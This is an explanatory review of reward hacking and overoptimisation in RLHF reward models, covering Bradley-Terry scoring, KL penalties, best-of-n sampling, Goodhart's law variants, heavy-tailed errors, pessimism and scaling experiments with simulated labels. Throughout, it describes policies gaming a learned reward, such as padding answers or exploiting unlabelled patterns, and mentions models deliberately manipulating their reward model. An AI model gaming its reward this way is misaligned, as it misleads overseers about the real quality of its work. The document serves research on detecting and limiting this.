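# Reward hacking and sparse human feedback in RLHF reward models, and the evidence for scalable feedback and adversarial testing

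## How a reward model is trained, and how a policy can exploit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. In early experiments on Atari games, people compared pairs of clips of a program playing and chose the better one. Around 2019 researchers began to apply RLHF to language models, at first for narrow jobs such as summarising, and it became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised through 2026) describes it as the part of a developer's training process that shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers use it alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

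RLHF depends on a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score estimating how much people would like that answer. Developers need one because training produces far more answers than people could read. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with higher scores, even where the scores differ from people's real judgement.

### From human comparisons to a score

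A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. When Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The first stage of RLHF is therefore supervised training, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. This produces a starting model that at least answers the question.

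The next step is to collect human comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, used written demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and then had the contractors rank several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking works well here because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

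To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If s(A) and s(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

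and the loss for a pair in which the labeller chose A is −log P(A preferred to B). Training adjusts the network to make this loss small on average over all the labelled pairs.

For example, a prompt might ask how to descale a kettle with vinegar. Answer A explains the method and says to rinse the kettle and boil fresh water before making tea. Answer B leaves out the rinsing. If the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a person prefers A. The labeller does prefer A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the correction to the network would have been more than twice as strong. If training later widens the gap to 2.0, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

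Only differences between scores matter here, because adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward model also returns a score for any text, even text quite unlike anything the labellers saw, and has no separate output to indicate a lack of evidence.

### Training against the score

In the last stage, the language model becomes a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person takes part in this loop, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

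Almost everyone adds a brake. What training maximises is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each answer that the policy writes, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives it and the probability the starting model gave it, and then averages over answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An answer that the starting model wrote once in a thousand tries and the policy writes once in ten contributes log 100, or 4.6 nats, and with β at 0.1 that costs it 0.46 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, and Lambert reports that most implementations still use one in 2026.

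Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. In the ideal policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(reward/β). When β is small, modest differences in reward can therefore outweigh large differences in probability under the starting model.

Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it requires no further training. Researchers draw n answers from the starting model, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the resulting distance from the starting model directly as log n − (n − 1)/n nats. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the distance grows slowly as n increases. Researchers favour best-of-n partly because it involves no training algorithm, so if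 the chosen answers get worse as n grows, the fault lies in the reward model's ranking.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is the standard that an experiment treats as the truth, and it may come from people or from a larger reward model standing in for them. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without meeting the goal the reward was meant to express. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also reports a stricter formal definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. The looser definition is more practical for chat models. An assistant that learns to open every reply with a compliment may raise its score while its answers stay as useful as before, and most people would still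 call that a hack.

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward, which at first rose with it, falls. Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may score very well on new prompts too, because it has learned to raise the proxy reward rather than the gold reward. Overfitting can still contribute to overoptimisation, because a reward model that has overfitted to a small set of comparisons is a worse proxy, and a policy trained on it has more errors to exploit.

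A learned reward can also fail differently from a written one. Developers often train coding models on unit tests, small programs that run the model's code and check the output. A policy can pass weak tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem, but a developer can read the tests, find the missing condition and add it. A reward model's errors are in billions of fitted weights, so there is no faulty line to correct, and nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Wang and colleagues stress that every evaluator reduces a complex goal to a limited signal. That is a fair point, but the difference matters more for human feedback, because further comparisons can improve a reward model but not a test suite.

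### The padded answer

Both Lambert and Wang and colleagues give needless length as a standard example of exploitation. An invented case shows how it could come about.

A company collects comparisons on household questions like the one about the kettle. The answers run from 50 to 300 words. When two answers differ by about 100 words, labellers pick the longer one 70% of the time because shorter answers tend to leave out a step, such as the rinsing. The labellers care about completeness, which is only correlated with length.

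A network could fit these labels by learning to detect missing steps, which takes some knowledge of kettles, or by learning to count words. Suppose for simplicity that it learns only to count words. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, so each extra hundred words adds 0.85 points. This reward model predicts the winner in 70% of the company's held-out comparisons, which looks respectable.

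The policy now trains against this reward model. The starting model usually writes 150 words. At first the policy drifts towards 250, and readers are happier because the starting model's longer answers are mostly the ones that include the rinsing step. Proxy and gold reward rise together. By 300 words the answers are complete, but each extra hundred words still adds 0.85 to the score. The easiest words to add are a restatement of the question, general advice on kitchen safety and a closing summary. A 600-word answer scores 3.8 points above a 150-word one, which implies that 98% of people would prefer it. That prediction extends a straight line beyond the data, since no labeller saw a 600-word answer.

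The KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the starting model writes one padded 600-word answer for every thousand 150-word answers, the ideal policy writes one for every 22 short answers with β at 1, and about two for every short answer with β at 0.5. The stronger penalty also limits the change that readers wanted. The odds of a 250-word answer over a 150-word one grow by a factor of 2.3 with β at 1, compared with 5.4 with β at 0.5. The penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, so it is the same for a good answer as for an equally rare bad one.

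Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, which becomes more common as n grows. A 600-word answer rarely appears among 16 draws, but at least one appears among 1,000 draws about 63% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it.

A real reward model learns many features besides length, so the pure word-counter is an exaggeration. The argument still holds as long as the model gives some weight to length itself, beyond the completeness that length stood for in the labels.

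### Three shortages of feedback

Researchers who call human feedback sparse may have any of three shortages in mind, and the padded answer could come from each of them.

Sometimes there are too few labels. Comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data supplier at around $500,000 for some six weeks of deliveries, and expects a buyer to throw away a good part of the early batches. Comparisons are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the kettle data, only comparisons between a short complete answer and a long one with a step missing can separate completeness from length. If one comparison in twenty is of this kind, a sample of 200 contains ten. If labellers favour the complete answer in 70% of such pairs, then in about one sample in seven it will win five or fewer of the ten, and there will be no reason in the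 data to prefer completeness to word count. With 20,000 comparisons there would be a thousand such pairs, and the preference for completeness would be clear.

Narrow coverage is a different problem, and more comparisons alone do not solve it. Coverage is how well the labelled answers represent those the policy will write later in training. A million comparisons among answers of under 300 words provide no data on 600-word answers. Training makes coverage worse because strong optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's data, as Wang and colleagues describe. In the InstructGPT work, most of the comparisons used answers from the supervised models, and only some used answers from policies already in reinforcement learning. Lambert reports a general preference for "on-policy" comparisons, which use answers from the current model or its close relatives. This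 preference is hard to satisfy because the labels start to become outdated as each round of training changes the model.

Each comparison gives the reward model only one bit of information, which is which of two answers a person preferred. Answer A may have beaten B because it included a rinsing step, had a friendlier tone, used a numbered list or ran forty words longer, and the label does not distinguish between these reasons. Some early interfaces let people mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training. Ranking several answers at once adds less information than the number of pairs suggests. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, but the ranking holds at most about 18 bits because many of the pairs follow from the others. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled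 such pairs into the data as if they were independent. The preferred answer can also be wrong. If two answers about cleaning a kettle both recommend bleach, one of them is still labelled as preferred.

These shortages compound one another. A one-bit label leaves open several explanations for why one answer was preferred, a small dataset contains too few pairs to distinguish them, and narrow coverage leaves out the answers on which they would disagree most. Where this happens, the reward model's score is a guess, but it looks the same as a score based on ten thousand comparisons.

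### Two remedies and the evidence for them

Scalable feedback is any method of getting more useful comparisons from an hour of human work, such as choosing which pairs to label, having an AI model do some of the rating, or collecting ratings from users. It is meant to fix the shortage of labels and, if new comparisons are collected as the policy changes, the shortage of coverage. In adversarial testing, someone deliberately searches for answers that the reward model scores far too high, such as the 600-word kettle answer, before a policy finds them. Adversarial training then adds those errors to the reward model's data or objective. A few hundred labels targeted this way might fix errors that a million ordinary ones would not. Both methods depend on whoever judges which answer is better, and if that judge also favors padding, more labels will reinforce the reward model's bias toward it.

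Different methods of studying reward hacking can establish different things. Theory can show what must happen under stated assumptions, such as how errors in the proxy limit the gain from optimising it, but not whether a particular reward model meets those assumptions. In experiments with simulated labels, a large reward model replaces human labellers. Gao and colleagues used this method because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed. The large model provides a gold score at every step, so researchers can vary the number of comparisons and see when the proxy and gold rewards diverge. These experiments cannot reveal the mistakes that people make, because people do not provide the labels.

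Only studies with human raters can test whether people like what the policy has learned to write or whether it has learned to fool them, but these studies are expensive and tend to be small. Attack experiments can prove that a reward model has a particular flaw, and retraining experiments can show whether the fix holds against a new attack. However, ordinary training would not always lead the policy to the flaws an attacker finds. Records of deployed systems show failures that affected real users at full scale, but they lack a control group and usually come from the company whose product failed.

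## What theory says about limited data and strong optimisation

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The adage about measures becoming targets is a later paraphrase. Neither version explains why the collapse happens. The explanation matters for reward models because extra human labels fix only some of the causes.

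### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often operate together. The simplest is regressional Goodhart. An imperfect metric is partly noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

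Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation reaches conditions where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds, as with the padded kettle answer. The relationship may have been an approximation based on too few observations, like a straight line fitted to a curve that bends further out. The world itself may also change, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge can handle and the gauge starts to read low.

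In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal rise together for a reason that changing the metric directly doesn't affect. For example, a teacher who alters recorded marks raises the metric without improving what students learn. Gao and colleagues give an example for reward models. If informative content makes answers both longer and better, making them longer in other ways doesn't improve their quality.

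Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. The equivalent in RLHF is a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that could. The theory below also mostly omits this case.

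### Noise alone only slows progress

Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Gao and colleagues derive what an answer with proxy score s is worth on average:

expected gold reward = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the factor is two thirds, so an answer with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2. Best-of-16 sampling then picks an answer with a proxy reward of about 2.2 and a gold reward of about 1.4, on average. With best-of-1,000, these rise to about 4.0 and 2.6. The gap between the two rewards widens from 0.7 to 1.3, but the gold reward still increases. Even with an error variance of 4, where the factor is only 0.2, a higher proxy reward still means a better answer on average, because a ratio of variances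 cannot be negative.

So this kind of noise makes a reward model too optimistic but cannot cause overoptimisation. However, the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or another mechanism caused the fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

Ordinary labels, in any quantity, help reduce noise. Part of the error comes from disagreement among labellers and chance variation in a small sample, and both average out as the dataset grows. If extra comparisons cut the error variance from 0.5 to 0.25, the answer that scores 3 is worth 2.4 instead of 2. All of this assumes that errors are rarely extreme and are independent of the answer's quality.

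### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Extreme values are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, they find only a very weak Goodhart's law. When it follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so the highest scores tend to come with lower values of the goal than the scores just below them.

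RLHF uses a KL penalty to keep the policy away from such extremes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward and stay arbitrarily close to the starting model, but are no more useful than it is.

For example, suppose the chance that a starting-model answer scores above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a million scores above 100. A policy that writes such answers one time in ten gets at least 10 points of average reward from them, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats from the starting model. If one in a thousand of its answers instead scores above 10,000, these also contribute at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to 0.02 nats. If one in 100,000 scores above a million, it falls to 0.0003 nats. Nearly everything the policy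 writes is then identical to the starting model's output, so average quality has hardly changed. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t) of exceeding t, each of these policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues find the opposite, that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor of exp(reward/β). Because the reward is quality plus error, this factor is the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β), and under independence the error factor does not affect the distribution of quality. If quality is normally distributed with variance 1, its average rises by 1/β, or 2 points when β is 0.5, however noisy the proxy is.

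Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have light or heavy tails, using two open ones built on models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. They also ran an automated search for strings of tokens with high scores. The best string beat the average score by only about 1.9 points, and the chat model was very unlikely to write it. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model. These results are evidence for light tails, but they come from two small models and a search that covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts. If a reward model does have a heavy tail, a developer can cap the reward. More labels on ordinary answers would not help, because the problem lies in answers that ordinary sampling almost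 never produces.

If a reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimisation shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error isn't independent, and they give a counterexample in which neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers and noisy about middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise on answers within one standard deviation of the average has a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 5, middling answers with large positive errors then outnumber excellent ones by more than 10,000 to one. The expected quality of answers above 5 is only about 0.36, and it never reaches 1 however hard one selects on the score, whereas with independent errors it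 would rise without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming independence, which makes it a better match for reward models, whose errors cluster in particular kinds of answer.

### A gap that the data do not reveal

Reward model errors tend to cluster where there are no labels. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers contains a bad pattern, such as confidently recommending a dangerous mixture of cleaning products. If the developers collect 2,000 comparisons, which cover 4,000 answers, the chance that none of them contains the pattern is 0.9999 to the power of 4,000, or about 0.67. In that case, the reward model is trained on no examples of the pattern, and its score for the pattern depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

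Suppose it extrapolates badly and gives the pattern a 6 when its true quality is −2. On everything else the reward model is perfect, and the quality of ordinary answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This reward model makes no mistakes at all on its training data. The pattern turns up in about one fresh pair in 5,000, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is at least 99.98%. Best-of-n sampling against it gives these results:

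| Answers drawn | Chance that the pattern is among them | Average proxy reward of the chosen answer | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Optimisation gives a worthwhile gain with up to 1,000 draws, but at 10,000 nearly all of that gain is lost, even though the proxy reward has kept rising. Best-of-10,000 is 8.2 nats from the starting model. Reinforcement learning can run into the same problem at a smaller distance, because a policy that writes the pattern in half its answers is only 3.9 nats away.

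More comparisons of the same kind would eventually help, but it would take about 15,000 of them, or 30,000 answers, to have a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least once, and a single example may not be enough to correct the score. However, a labeller who suspected the problem could write ten examples in an afternoon.

The example assumes, unfairly, that the network gets the unseen pattern wrong. A real network that has learned from other comparisons to give dangerous advice a low score may well do the same here. Coverage arguments do not predict which unseen patterns a network will handle correctly, so they can show that a low error rate is compatible with disaster, but not how often disaster follows.

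### From low error to low regret

The same point generalises. A policy's regret is the true reward of the best available policy minus the policy's own true reward. Training selects a policy that the reward model scores at least as high as the best one, so any regret must come from scoring errors. Regret is therefore at most the reward model's average error on the best policy's answers plus its average error on the trained policy's answers.

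Developers can't measure either of these in advance, but they can measure the average error on labelled answers. If no answer is more than R times as common in a policy's output as among the labelled answers, the average error on the policy's answers is at most R times the measured error. In the coverage example, the reward model is wrong by 8 points on one answer in 10,000, an average of 0.0008. For a policy that always writes the bad pattern, R is 10,000 and the error is the full 8 points. To guarantee regret of no more than 0.1 when R is that large, the measured error would have to be below 0.000005.

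*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still permit high regret, and regularising the policy does not remove the problem. The guarantee is almost useless for language models because R can be extremely large. In Kwa and colleagues' search, for example, the chat model would write the highest-scoring string with a probability of about e^(−1,340).

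More labels and better-placed labels both tighten the bound, but at very different rates. In simple statistical models, average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. If the developers instead choose which answers to label so that the pattern appears in 1% of them, R for that pattern falls from 10,000 to 100 with no extra labels.

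### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Some gaps between a reward model and what people want remain however many labels are collected, because labellers don't look at everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose reward depends on only some of them. A shared constraint forces trade-offs among the attributes.

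Their example is a content feed. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers reward only those two.

If the feed starts with 2 for revenue, 2 for engagement and 6.8 for each of the other two attributes, the total is 17.6. As the system shifts resources, the total climbs to 20, when every attribute is at 5. The reward is still rising at that point, so the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each at 7.1 and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1. The total rises and then falls, as in the table above, even though this example has no noise or sampling error.

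In this version no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a worse result for attributes that can fall much further. Their main condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete reward eventually drives utility below any given level, whichever algorithm is used. Unlimited loss seems unlikely in chat, where there is a limit to how bad one answer can be. It is much more plausible that utility would rise and then fall, since a reader's attention is also limited, and an answer that uses it on polish leaves less for accuracy.

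Revising the reward regularly changes the result. At the start, a little attention given to revenue adds more than three times as much utility as the same amount given to diversity. At 5 each, the gains are equal, and the designers should stop or reward something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps choosing to reward the attributes that currently matter most is guaranteed an improvement at each step, until no attribute deserves priority. The guarantee assumes that the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the system can waste resources freely, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

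This supports collecting comparisons throughout training, but only if labellers notice what the earlier reward left out. If they never check whether answers are true, another 100,000 comparisons will not make the reward measure truthfulness.

### Why no learned reward is fully safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is therefore hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward.

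The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, though the owner values it less. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because a set that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner.

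Even the better proxy reward can be hacked when policies may act randomly. It gives a score of 1 to a robot that cleans the attic every day, and 0.9 to one that cleans the attic and the kitchen nine days in ten and does nothing on the tenth, although their true values are 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act randomly, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The problem remains if the set is restricted to policies that nearly maximise the proxy or are nearly deterministic. However, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when there are only finitely many policies.

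Language models pick their words at random, and no finite set of comparisons will make a reward model exact enough to rank every policy correctly. More labels can still help, because a policy that exploits a reward model trained on more data may lose much less true reward. The theorem's definition of hackability counts a misranking of any size, even between policies that training might never visit. It also counts harmless cases where the truly better behaviour has the lower score and optimisation passes it by. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem does rule out a reward model so good that developers could optimise against it without restraint, so they have to limit the optimisation, limit the policies, or check the result before releasing it.

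### Pessimism where evidence is thin

One way to limit optimisation is to lower a score more when less evidence supports it. Researchers call this approach pessimism. They choose the policy that does best under the lowest rewards still compatible with the data.

Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer, plain, complete and exotic, with true qualities of 0, 1 and −2. Labellers compare complete answers with plain ones 1,000 times, and the complete ones win 731 times, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0. They compare an exotic answer with a plain one only once, and the exotic answer wins, which has a 12% chance of happening under the Bradley-Terry model. The best-fitting score for exotic answers is then infinite, because they won their only comparison, and a policy optimised for the fitted scores will produce only exotic answers. A pessimistic developer instead uses the lower 95% confidence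 bound on each score. For complete answers that is about 0.9. For exotic answers it is −2.9, because one win is compatible with a true winning chance as low as 5%, so a policy optimised for the lower bounds produces complete answers.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the ordinary best-fitting reward converges on the true one as comparisons accumulate, but that a policy trained on it can still do badly. They also prove that a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward does well if the comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy. With pessimism, the labels therefore need to cover good answers well, but they need not include an example of every bad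 pattern the policy might find, which would be infeasible for language. The drawback is that a pessimistic policy also avoids excellent answers that nobody has labelled.

The KL penalty roughly approximates pessimism, since answers that are rare under the starting model are often ones labellers haven't seen. But it penalises equally rare answers by the same amount, whether labellers have approved them a hundred times or never seen them. Proper pessimism would penalise the unseen answers more, which requires a reliable estimate of uncertainty. There is a standard way to calculate this when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A network that learns its own features has no equally reliable way to flag an answer unlike anything in its training data, and an overconfident bound gives little protection. Pessimism also doesn't help if labellers are consistently wrong. If people prefer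 padded answers in a thousand comparisons, those answers get a high score with a narrow margin of error, and the pessimistic policy learns to produce them.

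## Experiments with simulated labels: how exploitation grows with optimisation and shrinks with data

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can proceed before a reward model's errors outweigh the gains, and how many comparisons it takes to delay that point. The theory predicts neither for real reward models. Their experiments used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Other researchers have since reused the design, including some who retrain reward models on answers designed to get undeservedly high scores.

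### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues had a policy write pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning (RL).

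Every proxy was smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the size difference is meant to imitate real human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. It was still the top answer at 1,000 draws. At 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single prompt moves erratically like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

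### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas then fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

RL: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, α is the rate of gain from optimisation, and β is the rate at which exploitation reduces that gain. (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For RL, a single value of α worked for every proxy size.

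The best-of-n formula, αd − βd², peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The KL divergence there is α²/4β² nats, and the gold reward is α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and the gold reward is 1.25. With a worse reward model, whose β is a quarter higher at 0.25, the peak comes after about a tenth as many draws, at 4 nats or about 150 draws, and the gold reward is 1.

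| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its top. With β at 0.2, a developer who stops at 150 draws gives up 0.05 of gold reward and uses about 90% less compute. A developer who has the worse reward model but assumes it is the better one, and so draws 60,000 answers, loses a third of the possible gain. When β is uncertain, stopping too early is therefore a smaller mistake than stopping too late.

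The RL formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1, with a gold reward of βd at that point. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats and the gold reward is 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gold reward to 1.79. Small reductions in β matter a lot under this formula because the peak distance depends exponentially on β.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is still good, because they chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold close to the starting model.

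A KL divergence that is safe for one optimisation method may not be safe for another. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much larger KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL peaked somewhat higher. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because a policy can change a lot without affecting either reward, or change very little in a way that exploits the proxy.

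### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. For best-of-n, they also tested every combination of proxy size and dataset size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that threshold they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster, but the larger models did not need much less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this, so the threshold may be specific to their set-up.

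They also checked whether the small datasets failed because training on them was too short. A reward model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, and four passes over them brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as the four passes, brought it to 0.655. The gold reward after optimisation didn't change with the extra passes but rose substantially with the extra comparisons. A developer short of labels therefore can't make up for it by training longer on the ones available.

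Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the effect of data, because α and β changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the size of the model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They start from an idealised problem in which the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of those answers relevant. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, they prove that

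average gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part containing K limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance, however good its information, and the part containing M limits how much can be learned from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, carry no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of N normal draws lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average.

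If p is 0.01, the maximum gain is 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as many labels do not quite double it. The formula also implies that ten times as many comparisons justify optimising over at most about 2.3 nats of extra distance, which in best-of-n sampling means ten times as many draws.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted shape on recent open models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, and recorded the highest gold reward on the curve. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. When they sampled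 the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the √log M fits explained around 95%.

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line in plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%) and slightly better when its labels were noisy. Tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. The fitted curve has no threshold at 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because Qwen3 models start out better at recognising a good answer than small GPT-3 models did.

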